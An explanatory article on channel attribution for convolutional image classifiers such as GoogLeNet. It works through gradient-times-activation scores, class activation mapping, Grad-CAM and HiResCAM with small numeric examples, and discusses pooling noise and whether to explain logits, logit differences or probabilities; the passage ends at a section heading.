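# Channel attribution in neural networks: measuring how much each learned detector contributes to a classification

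## Channels, positions and the question channel attribution answers

Channel attribution is a technique for explaining the output of an image classifier. The classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "Labrador retriever" or "tiger cat". Between the pixels and the scores are many layers of learned detectors for features such as edges, fur and ears. Channel attribution gives each detector in one of these layers a number, which is positive if the detector raised the score being explained for this picture and negative if it lowered it. The more familiar saliency map instead gives numbers to places in the picture and shows them as a heatmap.

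The technique developed alongside convolutional neural networks. According to *Lecture 5* of a Stanford course (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), these networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and transformers, a different design, have since taken over. *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, still describes convolutional networks as a cornerstone of the field, alongside vision transformers.

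### The same detectors at every position

In an example from the slides by Li and colleagues, the input is a colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three numbers (red, green, blue) for each pixel. A filter is a block of weights, here 5 by 5 by 3, or 75 weights. To apply the filter to one patch of the image, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the 75 products and adds a constant. Roughly, the result is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. The network then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the calculation. The filter fits in 28 positions across the image (32 − 5 + 1) and 28 down, so the sweep produces a 28 by 28 grid of numbers, called the filter's activation map.

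The weights stay the same during the sweep, so a single detector runs at every position. An ear in the top left corner of a photograph and an ear in the bottom right activate the same detector, but in different cells of its map.

Each filter produces one map, so a layer with six filters produces six maps. Stacking them gives a block of 28 by 28 by 6 numbers. The slides also describe the same block as a 28 by 28 grid with a list of six numbers at each point. Channel attribution and saliency maps differ in which of these descriptions they start from.

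For each image, a convolutional layer produces an activation tensor, a three-dimensional array of numbers indexed by height, width and channel. A channel is one learned detector together with its map of activations over all positions. (The red, green and blue planes of a photograph are also called channels, but they come with the image and are not learned.) A position is one height and width location, taken across all channels. A neuron is a single entry of the tensor, which is one detector at one position.

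After a convolution, the network usually applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Each activation is then either zero, meaning the detector did not fire, or positive. The next layer's filters slide over the resulting tensor just as the first filters slid over the image. Each filter spans the full depth of its input, so a detector in a later layer can use the output of every detector in the previous layer. In the first layer of AlexNet, a network from 2012, training often produced filters that match slanted edges or pairs of opposing colours. Deeper layers tend to have detectors for larger structures, such as eyes and letters.

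Real layers are much bigger than the one on the slides. *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, by Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, described GoogLeNet, their entry in the 2014 ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. (The network is also called InceptionV1, as in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*.) GoogLeNet takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. Its layer inception4d, about two thirds of the way up, outputs 528 channels on a 14 by 14 grid. These channels come from four banks of filters side by side: 112 filters that cover a single position, 288 that cover a 3 by 3 patch, 64 that cover a 5 by 5 patch, and another 64 that follow a pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood. The layer therefore has 103,488 activations for each image, which can be divided in three natural ways.

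| Cut | What one piece contains | Pieces in inception4d |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | one detector at one position, a single number | 103,488 |
| Position | all 528 detectors at one position | 196 |
| Channel | one detector at all 196 positions | 528 |

A unit is anything that receives a score. It can be any of the pieces in the table, a group of channels, or a mixture of these.

### From activations to a class score

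Above inception4d, GoogLeNet has three more modules of the same type, then a step that averages each of the last 1,024 channels over its positions, then a linear layer that turns the 1,024 averages into 1,000 numbers, one for each class. These numbers are the logits. They can take any value, so a final step, softmax, converts them into probabilities that add up to one. If S_c is the logit of class c, its probability is

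p_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k),

where the sum runs over all the classes. Logits of 5, 3 and 1, for example, become probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Since every logit appears in the denominator, the probability of "Labrador retriever" can go up merely because the logit of "tiger cat" went down.

Each explanation accounts for a single number, called the target. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on this family of methods, describes the target as either a logit or a softmax probability. The difference between two logits also works for explaining why one class scored higher than another.

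Everything above inception4d is a function from its 103,488 activations to the target. The gradient of this function gives, for each activation, the rate at which the target rises or falls as that activation grows slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all 103,488 rates in one backward pass.

### From gradient to contribution

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines attribution as giving scores to the things that an output may depend on. These can be input features such as pixels, training examples, or internal components of the model. Channel attribution is a form of component attribution, while the usual saliency map scores pixels.

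Some methods use the gradient itself as the score, but the gradient can miss how much each feature contributes to a particular output. Landecker, Thomure and colleagues showed this with a small example in *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks* (2013). Let a classifier compute f = 2x₁ + 2x₂. The input (3, −1) gives 6 − 2 = 4, and the input (−1, 3) gives −2 + 6 = 4. The gradient is 2 for both features in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between the features or the inputs. The contributions are 6 and −2 for the first input and −2 and 6 for the second, which shows that the positive output is due entirely to x₁ in the first case and to x₂ in the second.

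A contribution is the signed share of the target that a method assigns to a unit. In the example, it equals the feature's value multiplied by its gradient. For a hidden layer, the same product is called gradient times activation. It is the simplest way to score channels, but in a network with nonlinear steps it only approximates a unit's effect. Another approach, ablation, replaces a unit's activation with zero, its mean or some other fixed value, then reruns the rest of the network and measures how much the output changes.

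Landecker and colleagues took the idea of a contribution from work by Poulin and others in 2006 on classifiers that add up their evidence. Their method, contribution propagation, extended the idea to networks with several layers. It works backwards from the classifier to the pixels, dividing each node's contribution among the nodes that feed into it. They tried it on a network that distinguished chairs from dalmatians with 94 per cent accuracy. They examined 60 classified test images and judged that in 5 of them the background had contributed more than the object. Per-image contributions inside a network, and their use for catching a classifier that is right for a poor reason, are therefore older than channel attribution. However, Landecker and colleagues displayed the contributions as coloured maps over the image, which show where the evidence lies but do not identify which detectors supplied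 it.

### Cutting by detector

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues named channel attribution in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article in the online journal Distill. They worked with GoogLeNet and criticised saliency maps for scoring individual pixels. They argued that a pixel is a poor unit for attribution because its meaning depends on its neighbours, it changes with brightness and contrast, and it is far removed from a concept like "retriever". They also objected that a saliency map usually covers only one class at a time. Scoring positions in a hidden layer helps with the first problem, since an activation there can represent something like an ear. But each position's score combines every detector at that position, 528 of them in the layer inception4d, so a bright patch over a dog's head doesn't show whether the evidence was the ear, the snout or the fur.

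Olah and colleagues cut the tensor by channel and computed how much each detector contributed to the final output. A list of channel numbers and scores would not have helped much. In a blog post with the same title as the article, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) gave "neuron 538 fired a little bit" as an example of a finding that is of little use even to experts. They therefore attached to each detector a picture of what it detects, made by feature visualization. As Koop (2021) describes it in a university course, this method starts with random noise and repeatedly tweaks it using derivatives. Here the tweaking continues until the chosen detector responds strongly. Olah and colleagues called the pairing of activations with such pictures a semantic dictionary. They preferred pictures to verbal labels because labels lose detail. For example, GoogLeNet has several detectors that all fit the label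 "floppy ear" but appear to differ in how droopy the ear is, how long it is and what surrounds it.

The article's main example uses that detector. GoogLeNet detects floppy ears in a photograph of a labrador retriever, which raises the probability of "Labrador retriever". One figure compares the evidence for that class with the evidence for "tiger cat", using icons to show which channels favoured each. The channels come from the layer that the article calls mixed4d, also known as inception4d.

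A larger diagram covers several layers at once, showing the icons of the channels in each layer that contributed most to the classification. Hovering over an icon brings up a heatmap of where that channel fired on the photograph, along with the classes that the channel most supports. Clicking on an icon highlights the channels in lower layers that contributed most to the selected channel, and the channels in higher layers that it supported most. Besides a class score, the method can target any number that the network computes later on, including the activation of another detector, so a reader can follow evidence up through the network, for example from a texture detector to a body part detector and then to a breed of dog.

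A channel score covers all 196 positions at once, so it doesn't show where the detector fired, just as a position score doesn't show which detector fired. The heatmap that appears on hovering restores the location, and Olah and colleagues found the floppy-ear result much more interesting with that information. Scoring every neuron would keep both the detector and the location, but the list would be too long to read. Olah and colleagues described their interfaces as speculative. They used gradient times activation for the scores and remarked that almost any other method could be used instead.

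*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) uses "channel attribution" more loosely, for a mask that an optimiser fits for each image, with a value between 0 and 1 for every channel. The mask can mark a channel as important, but it cannot show that the channel counted against the class because it has no negative values.

### The question, stated exactly

Channel attribution measures how much a particular detector changed a particular output for a particular image. Two related questions are easy to confuse with this one.

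One question about a detector is what it responds to. The answer covers all possible images, so a floppy-ear detector is still a floppy-ear detector when the photograph shows a teapot. Feature visualization addresses this question, and its pictures make channel scores readable, but a picture of an ear doesn't show whether the ear mattered to a given classification.

The other is how strongly the detector fired, which can be read directly from its activation. Many studies of hidden layers measure only this. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms from neuroscience to explain the difference. A unit has a receptive field, its sensitivity to the input, and a projective field, its effect on the output. Activations reflect only the receptive field, while contributions combine both. The paper measured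 activations and contributions in ResNet-50, another convolutional classifier, over the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set. Contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations at every layer examined. Many detectors fire on a typical image, but only a small fraction of them have much effect on the classification.

Contributions can also be negative, unlike activations after a ReLU. Melander and colleagues point out that a highly active unit may be lowering the output. Suppose a photograph shows a puppy next to a kitten, and the floppy-ear channel fires strongly on the puppy. That channel could well raise the logit for "Labrador retriever" and lower the logit for "tiger cat", but ranking the channels by activation would put it in the same place for both classes.

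An attribution score also does not carry over from one photograph to the next. The layers above the detector are nonlinear, so the effect of one unit depends heavily on the input and on the other units' activations. The same ear detector can fire just as strongly on a different photograph and add more, less or nothing to the Labrador score.

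## How one set of contributions gives both channel scores and saliency maps

Gradient times activation comes from treating the layers above a detector as if they were linear. Let a(p,k) be the activation of channel k at position p, let g(p,k) be its gradient, and let F be the function that turns the whole layer A into the target. If each activation moves to some new value a′(p,k), a first-order Taylor expansion, which extends the function along its current slope, predicts

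F(A′) ≈ F(A) + Σ_p Σ_k g(p,k) · [a′(p,k) − a(p,k)].

Now switch the whole layer off, so that every a′(p,k) is zero. After rearranging, the prediction becomes

F(A) − F(0) ≈ Σ_p Σ_k a(p,k) · g(p,k).

The left side is how much the layer's activity raised the target above its value when all the layer's neurons are zero. On the right side, each term a(p,k)·g(p,k) is one neuron's contribution, which is the predicted fall in the target when only that neuron is set to zero.

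The prediction would be exact if F were linear. Networks built from convolutions, ReLUs, pooling and linear layers are piecewise linear. *Privileged Attribution Constrained Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition* (Bonnard, Dapogny and colleagues, 2022) uses this property to justify the same product. As long as the same ReLUs stay on and each max-pooling step selects the same activations, the target equals the sum of all the products plus a constant. But the constant differs from image to image, and switching off a whole layer changes which ReLUs above it are on. The estimate can therefore be far off, most obviously where the target has saturated and the gradient is close to zero. Melander and colleagues also describe the product as prone to noisy fluctuations, and they used a different method for their main results.

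### A worked example

Suppose a layer has only four channels and four positions, and the target is the logit for "Labrador retriever".

| Channel | Activations at positions 1 to 4 | Gradients at positions 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ear | 4, 2, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Snout | 1, 3, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Whisker | 3, 0, 0, 1 | −1, −1, −0.5, −1 |
| Fur | 0, 2, 2, 0 | 0, 1, −1, 0 |

A channel's gradient can differ from place to place, even though every convolution runs the same filters everywhere, because the ReLUs in later layers are on in some places and off in others. For example, fur next to a snout at position 2 might feed a dog-head detector, while fur at position 3 feeds a detector that counts against a Labrador.

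Each channel's contribution at each position is its activation there multiplied by the gradient of the class score with respect to that activation. Adding the contributions over positions gives a score for each channel, and adding them over channels gives a saliency map.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Channel score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **3** |
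| Snout | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | **4** |
| Whisker | −3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | **−4** |
| Fur | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | **0** |
| Position score | **0** | **6** | **−2** | **−1** | **3** |

The last column is the channel attribution. The last row, laid out on the layer's grid and enlarged to the size of the photograph, is a saliency map. The column and the row each add up to 3 because they sum the same cells. The two explanations therefore always have the same total evidence, grouped by channel in one and by position in the other.

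Both groupings can hide contributions that cancel out. The detectors at position 1 contribute 2, 1 and −3, which sum to 0, so the position is blank on the saliency map and a reader would take it for background. Ignoring signs, they contribute 6 units of evidence, as much as those at position 2, the brightest spot on the map. Similarly, fur scores 0 in the list of channels because it added 2 in one place and subtracted 2 in another.

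Both zeros are correct. If the linear estimate holds, silencing the fur detector everywhere would leave the logit unchanged, and so would blanking out position 1. But fur still affected the logit, which would have been 2 higher without the fur at position 3.

One remedy is to add up the positive and negative contributions separately. Fur then scores +2 and −2, and position 1 scores +3 and −3, which makes the cancellation visible. Melander and colleagues did this for the channels of ResNet-50, using contributions from their preferred method. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones. This link weakened towards the output, where each channel's contributions came closer to having a single sign. A small net score is therefore weaker evidence of irrelevance in an early layer than in a late one. They suggest that early channels need both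 signs to remove redundancy, because the edges and textures they detect are strongly correlated across an image.

Taking absolute values would also prevent cancellation. Bonnard and colleagues multiply the activation by the absolute gradient, which suited their goal of training a network to rely on certain parts of the face. But explaining a classification requires the signs that this method discards. In the example, snout, whisker and fur would all score 4, although snout supported the class, whisker opposed it and fur did both.

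### Class activation mapping: an exact split

For one common design of network, the linear estimate is no longer an estimate. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with classifiers that end as GoogLeNet does: after the last convolutional layer come only an average of each channel over its N positions and a linear layer. With w_k for the weight that connects channel k to the class and b for the bias, a constant, the logit is

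S = b + Σ_k w_k · (1/N) Σ_p a(p,k).

Nothing here is nonlinear. The gradient for channel k is w_k/N at every position, each neuron contributes w_k·a(p,k)/N, and the contributions add up to exactly S − b. Swapping the order of the two sums gives

S = b + (1/N) Σ_p [Σ_k w_k · a(p,k)].

The expression in square brackets has one value for each position, and these values form the class activation map. The bias belongs to no position or channel. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it hardly affected accuracy. Draelos and Carin (2020) later pointed out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that this was unnecessary, since the derivative of a constant is zero and the bias therefore drops out.

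In this design, a last-layer channel has the same gradient at every position, and its activations after a ReLU are never negative, so its contributions all have the same sign and cannot cancel each other out. This prevents the problem with fur in the worked example, but not the problem at position 1, because channels with positive and negative weights can still fire in the same place.

GoogLeNet's last grid is only 7 by 7. Zhou and colleagues removed the layers after inception4e to get a 14 by 14 grid, added a new convolutional layer with 1,024 channels and trained the result further. The modified network was somewhat less accurate, leaving the right class out of its top five guesses for 13.2 per cent of validation images, up from 11.3 per cent. To test the maps, they drew a box around the largest region above 20 per cent of the map's peak. A guess counted as correct only if both the class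 and the box were right. The error over five guesses was 43.0 per cent, against 50.6 per cent for boxes drawn from pixel gradients on the original GoogLeNet. The network was trained without any boxes.

The formula for the logit already contains the channel attribution before the sums are swapped, since the score of channel k is w_k times the channel's average activation. The map sums over the channels, so it no longer shows their separate scores. Zhou and colleagues examined channels separately in a short section on "class-specific units". They found that detectors of dog faces and body fur mattered for "Lakeland terrier", and that detectors of sofas, tables and fireplaces mattered for "living room". But they ranked the channels by weight alone. The weights are the same for every photograph, so the ranking describes the class in general, and the fireplace channel keeps its rank even for a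 living room with no fireplace, where it contributes nothing.

### Grad-CAM: averaging the gradient first

Many networks have more than an average and a linear layer after their last convolution. VGG-16, for instance, has several fully connected layers there, so no single weight links a channel to a class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the missing weight with an average gradient. The method takes four steps:

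1. Compute the gradient of the class logit at every position of every channel.
2. Average each channel's gradient over the N positions, which gives the weight α_k = (1/N) Σ_p g(p,k).
3. Multiply each channel's activation map by its weight and add up the results, which gives L(p) = Σ_k α_k · a(p,k).
4. Apply a ReLU, so that only positive values remain.

Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU to keep only the evidence in favour of the class. They expected negative regions to belong to other objects in the picture, and found that maps located objects less well without this step. Where the network ends in an average and a linear layer, the gradient is the same at every position, so averaging it changes nothing and Grad-CAM reproduces the class activation map up to a constant factor. Grad-CAM does not require changes to the network, so VGG-16 kept its original single-guess classification error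 of 30.4 per cent, compared with 33.4 per cent for the version rebuilt for class activation mapping. Its localisation error was also slightly lower, at 56.5 against 57.2 per cent.

When the gradient does vary over positions, the average matters. In the worked example, the weights are 0.35 for ear, 0.75 for snout, −0.875 for whisker and 0 for fur. At position 1 the map is

0.35 × 4 + 0.75 × 1 − 0.875 × 3 + 0 × 0 = −0.475,

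and the values at the other positions are 2.95, 0 and −0.875. The true sums of contributions were 0, 6, −2 and −1. The evidence against the class at position 3 came entirely from fur, whose gradients of 1 and −1 average to zero, so it has disappeared. Position 1, where the evidence balanced, now counts slightly against the class. The total has dropped from 3 to 1.6.

Some of the loss comes from positions where a detector did not fire. The ear channel did not fire at positions 3 and 4, but its low gradients there reduce its weight from 0.5 to 0.35. A channel's contributions add up to N times its average activation times its average gradient, plus N times the covariance of the two. The covariance is large when a detector fires mostly where its gradient is highest. Grad-CAM keeps only the first term, which reduces the ear channel's total from 3 to 2.1.

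Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on 2,510 photographs against occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the score changes. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a finer pixel-level map, had a rank correlation of 0.261 with the occlusion results, compared with 0.168 for the pixel-level map alone. Including Grad-CAM improved the agreement with occlusion, though a correlation of 0.261 leaves most of the ranking unexplained.

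Like class activation mapping, Grad-CAM computes a weight for each channel and normally uses it only to produce a heatmap. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* criticised class activation methods for this, arguing that projecting everything back onto the input image wastes what the hidden layers could reveal. A later version of the Grad-CAM paper made some use of the weights themselves. Selvaraju and colleagues took a VGG-16 trained to recognise scenes, named the channels of its last convolutional layer with an automatic method, and listed the five channels with the highest weights and the five with the lowest. For a picture classified as a bookstore, the highest weights belonged to detectors of things like books and shelves, and the lowest to detectors of sky, road, water and cars.

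The weights in those lists are average gradients. They have not been multiplied by activations, so they are not channel attributions. For example, a bookstore photograph usually contains no sky, and if the sky detector did not fire, it contributed nothing to the score, however negative its weight. The low end of the list shows what would have counted against "bookstore" had it been in the picture. This is useful, but it does not explain the score the picture received.

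### HiResCAM: leaving out the average

Draelos and Carin objected to the averaging step. Once a channel has a single weight, its part of the heatmap must have the same pattern as its activation map, or exactly the reverse pattern if the weight is negative. The network above may have used the channel's activity at one position and ignored or penalised it at another, and a single weight cannot express that. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies activation by gradient at each position and then adds over channels:

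H(p) = Σ_k a(p,k) · g(p,k).

HiResCAM is the saliency map that corresponds to channel scores computed from gradient times activation (the bottom row of the contribution table).

The proof that HiResCAM is faithful covers networks with a single fully connected layer after the last convolution. In these networks, the logit is a weighted sum of all the activations plus a bias, with a separate weight for each channel at each position. The gradient equals that weight, so the products of gradient and activation are the terms the network sums to compute the logit. Grad-CAM averages each channel's weights over all positions, and the network does not use these averages to compute the logit. The proof guarantees that HiResCAM highlights every position whose net effect is to raise the class score. Contributions from different channels can still cancel at a position, so position 1 of the worked example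 would stay dark.

After the usual ReLU, the two methods would produce the same map for the worked example, with position 2 lit and the rest dark. They differ in how they handle evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues show this evidence by reversing the sign of the gradient and then following the same steps as before.

| Evidence against the class | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
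|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.475 | 0 | 0 | 0.875 |

HiResCAM puts the strongest opposing evidence at position 3. Grad-CAM leaves position 3 blank and marks position 1 instead.

Draelos and Carin used real photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection with outlines drawn around objects of 20 classes. They built variants of the networks ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that ended in one fully connected layer, then measured the distance between each method's map and the terms that made up the logit, with zero meaning a perfect match. HiResCAM scored zero throughout, as the proof guarantees. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both in the ResNet variant. The experiment shows that the averaging error occurs in trained networks as well as in made-up examples.

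Grad-CAM was somewhat better at outlining objects. Its overlap with the hand-drawn outlines averaged 31.8 per cent on the ResNet variant and 29.4 per cent on the DenseNet variant, compared with 29.1 and 28.9 per cent for HiResCAM. The researchers also showed 250 pairs of maps to crowd workers and collected 3,750 judgements. For most classes, the workers more often found the Grad-CAM map bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For dogs, they called the Grad-CAM map bigger in 71 per cent of comparisons and the HiResCAM map bigger in 14 per cent. For potted plants, they more often called the HiResCAM map bigger, in 68 per cent of comparisons compared with 22 per cent for Grad-CAM.

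Draelos and Carin argue that none of this counts in Grad-CAM's favour as an explanation. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a correct map should highlight the tracks, and it will overlap poorly with the train. The argument seems right, and it applies equally to the localisation results for class activation mapping and the original Grad-CAM. Those results show that the maps are good at finding objects, but they don't establish what the classifier relied on. A map that spreads over the whole object can hide the classifier's reliance on a corner of it. Draelos and Carin give examples from chest scans in which Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lung.

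The choice between HiResCAM and Grad-CAM affects fewer networks than the title of the HiResCAM paper suggests. ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet in their standard forms end in an average and one linear layer, so class activation mapping, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps at the last convolutional layer. The experiments therefore needed modified versions of these networks. With several fully connected layers, or at an earlier layer such as inception4d, neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM is guaranteed to be faithful. HiResCAM still suits channel attribution better in those cases, because its map and the channel scores add up to the same total.

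Even here, individual channels are mostly not shown. For one illustration, Draelos and Carin drew the twelve channels, out of 512, with the highest average of gradient times activation. This average is the channel's attribution divided by the number of positions, so it ranks the channels by attribution. They also picked the top twelve by Grad-CAM's version of the product, which averages the gradient first, and ten channels were on both lists. For that picture at least, averaging the gradient changed the heatmap much more than the list of top channels.

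### Noise from pooling

Saliency maps made from raw gradients in layers well below the output often look like checkerboards. One cause is max pooling, which passes the whole gradient back to the largest activation in each window and none to the others. In a layer just before pooling with non-overlapping 2 by 2 windows, three out of four positions therefore get zero gradient. Bonnard and colleagues noticed this when their training method did worse at such layers. GoogLeNet's downsampling windows are 3 by 3 and move two positions at a time, so some positions lie in four windows and others in only one, which adds a regular pattern to the gradient.

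Convolutions that skip every other position have a similar effect. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with a 2 by 2 filter whose weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1. The filter moves in steps of two, so its −1 always falls on the same quarter of the positions. Even on a uniform image, those positions get a gradient of −1 and the rest get 1.

The *Building Blocks* article used two corrections, but only for its spatial maps. It shared each window's gradient among the inputs in proportion to their activations, and it cancelled out the remaining checkerboard. An example shows why channel scores need the first correction less. One window has activations 6, 3, 1 and 0, and the gradient arriving from above is 1.

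| | Gradients | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 6 |
| Shared by activation | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 3.6, 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 4.6 |

The raw gradient accounts for all of the 6 that the pooling step passed on, but it locates the contribution unreliably. If the 3 had been 5.9, it would still have received no credit, and a slight change to the photograph could have given it all the credit. Adding over positions removes this problem because all four activations belong to the same channel. Sharing the gradient among the activations makes the saliency map steadier but loses part of the total, so the article's smoothed saliency maps no longer have to add up to the same number as its channel scores.

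A smoothed gradient is also the true gradient of a different network. One of Herdt and colleagues' fixes for skipping convolutions averages four slightly shifted copies of the gradient, and building the same averaging into the forward pass gives the network for which the smoothed gradient is the true one. They found that this change lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.2 to 73.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and from 73.3 to 53.3 per cent for ResNet-34, so a clean map of ResNet-34 made this way describes a much less accurate network. They had more success training small replacement layers to imitate the originals, which lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 points and reduced a measure of noise in the gradient maps by 31.5 per cent on average across the networks and layers they tested.

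### Which sum to use

Adding the contributions over positions estimates how the target would change if one detector were set to zero everywhere, and adding them over channels estimates the change if every detector were set to zero at one position. Which sum is more useful depends on how the evidence is spread. Suppose a grass detector in inception4d contributes 0.02 at each of its 196 positions. Its channel score is 3.92, which may put it near the top of the list, but it adds only a faint, even tint to the saliency map. If instead all 528 detectors contribute 0.01 at the same position, that position scores 5.28 and is bright on the map, but no detector stands out in the list.

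Some questions can be answered only from the individual cells, such as whether a detector helped in one part of the picture and hurt in another, or whether a blank area of the map was empty or held evidence that cancelled. A simple test for cancellation is to add up the absolute values as well as the signed ones. In the worked example, the absolute contributions come to 15 and the net total is 3, so most of the evidence cancels somewhere. Fur has an absolute total of 4 and a net score of 0, so its row is worth examining cell by cell.

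At four bytes a number, the contributions for inception4d take up only about 400 kilobytes per image, so it makes sense to keep every cell, show the two sums, and inspect rows or columns where the absolute and net totals differ widely. The row should show contributions rather than activations, because a heatmap of where the fur detector fired would show positions 2 and 3 as equally bright, even though one raised the Labrador score and the other lowered it.

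## Choosing the layer and the output to explain

Channel contributions depend on the layer chosen and the output value being explained. A different choice of either can change how the channels rank, even for the same photograph and method.

### One class, or one class against another

Suppose a photograph shows a dog, and two channels contribute to the logits for "dog" and "cat" as follows.

| Channel | Dog logit | Cat logit | Dog minus cat |
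|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Channel A might detect fur and channel B a long snout. A scores 3 and B scores 1 when the target is the dog logit, but A scores 0 and B scores 2 when the target is the difference between the two logits. The scores for the difference, in the last column, can be found by scoring the channels for each class and subtracting, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients.

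Both rankings are correct, because fur helps distinguish a dog from a teapot but not from a cat.

Single logits also have a weakness that comes from softmax, which gives the same probabilities when the same amount is added to every logit. Training therefore does not constrain such shifts, as *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out. For example, adding 5 to the weight that connects the fur channel to each of the 1,000 classes would raise fur in the ranking for every class, yet the network would classify every photograph exactly as before. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, proved the equivalent result for saliency maps, that adding any one pattern to every class's map leaves the probabilities unchanged. The difference between two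 classes' logits avoids this problem because the added amount cancels.

### Explaining a probability

A probability brings in the other classes automatically. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out the derivative of softmax:

∂p_c/∂S_i = p_c(δ_ic − p_i),

where δ_ic is 1 if i and c are the same class and 0 otherwise. Raising the logit of class c therefore raises its probability at the rate p_c(1 − p_c), and raising a rival's logit lowers it at the rate p_c·p_i. If C_i is a channel's contribution to logit i, its contribution to p_c under gradient times activation is

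p_c Σ_i p_i (C_c − C_i).

This is a sum of the differences between class c and each rival class, each weighted by the rival's probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives the same formula for Grad-CAM maps.

Suppose the logits for dog, cat and teapot are 5, 3 and 1, which give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Suppose also that neither channel affects the teapot logit. Channel B then contributes 0.22 to the dog probability and channel A only 0.04, because cat is the main competing class.

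The other classes' probabilities add up to 1 − p_c, so every contribution contains the factor p_c(1 − p_c). This factor is 0.25 when p_c is 0.5, about 0.01 at 0.99 and about 0.001 at 0.999. It is the same for all channels, so it doesn't change their order for one photograph. But the photographs the network classifies most confidently would contribute almost nothing to an average over many photographs. Using the log odds, log(p_c/(1 − p_c)), as the target removes the factor. The scores in the example then become 1.88 for B and 0.36 for A.

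A probability also adds another nonlinear step, which gradients approximate poorly. Setting channel A to zero would change the logits to 2, 0 and 1 and lower the dog probability from 0.87 to 0.67, a drop about five times the estimate. With A active, both animals score well above the teapot, which becomes a serious rival only when A is removed. The log odds have the same problem. Subtracting one logit from another is linear and adds no error of this kind, so a logit difference is the safer target when there is one obvious rival.

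Published advice conflicts on whether to explain logits or probabilities. Lerma and Lucas recommend logits for Grad-CAM because the gradients of probabilities can vanish, but they recommend probabilities for methods that add up gradients along a path. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found nearly the reverse, with class activation methods doing better on probabilities and path methods on logits. Vanishing gradients are a weak argument against probabilities for a single Grad-CAM map, since shrinking every channel's gradient by the same factor makes the map fainter without changing its pattern.

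### Comparing with every class at once

When there is no obvious rival, one option is to subtract the mean over all n classes:

S_c − (1/n) Σ_k S_k.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proposed the equivalent correction to the weights of the last layer, so that a neuron that supports every class equally scores zero. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018), Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje applied the subtraction to hidden-layer neurons in a network that recognises handwritten digits.

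Subtracting a channel's mean contribution across classes can have little effect when there are many classes. Suppose channel A contributes 3 to "dog" and channel B contributes 1. Over dog, cat and teapot, their mean contributions are 2 and 0, so both score 1 for "dog". With 1,000 classes, and no effect on any class except dog and cat, A scores 2.994 and B still scores 1. The score now compares "dog" with an average class, in which the cat has almost no weight.

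Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), found that subtracting the mean left Grad-CAM maps almost unchanged on a classifier of 200 bird species. Training gives a further reason to expect a small effect. The gradients of the usual loss with respect to the logits sum to zero over the classes, so ordinary gradient descent never changes the average of the last layer's weights over the classes. The shared component therefore keeps its value from random initialisation, which is usually small. Subtracting the mean takes little computation and protects against an arbitrary shift, but it does not replace a comparison with a plausible rival.

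Wang and Wang instead weight each rival by its share of the probability that the target class did not get. They prove that, for gradient methods, this is equivalent to explaining the probability, up to the common factor. They tested maps made by summing gradient times activation over channels, among others, on bird photographs where the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. They kept only the regions marked as favouring that species, blurred the rest and measured its probability relative to the top species. This relative probability rose from an average of 0.29 to 0.45 with maps of the single logit and to 0.75 with the weighted maps. Keeping only the regions marked as opposing the species should have lowered its relative probability, which fell to 0.18 with the weighted maps but rose to 0.42 with the single-logit maps. The test favours a contrastive target because it compares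 two classes, but with the single-logit maps the opposing regions changed the relative probability in the wrong direction.

### How competition between classes sharpens maps

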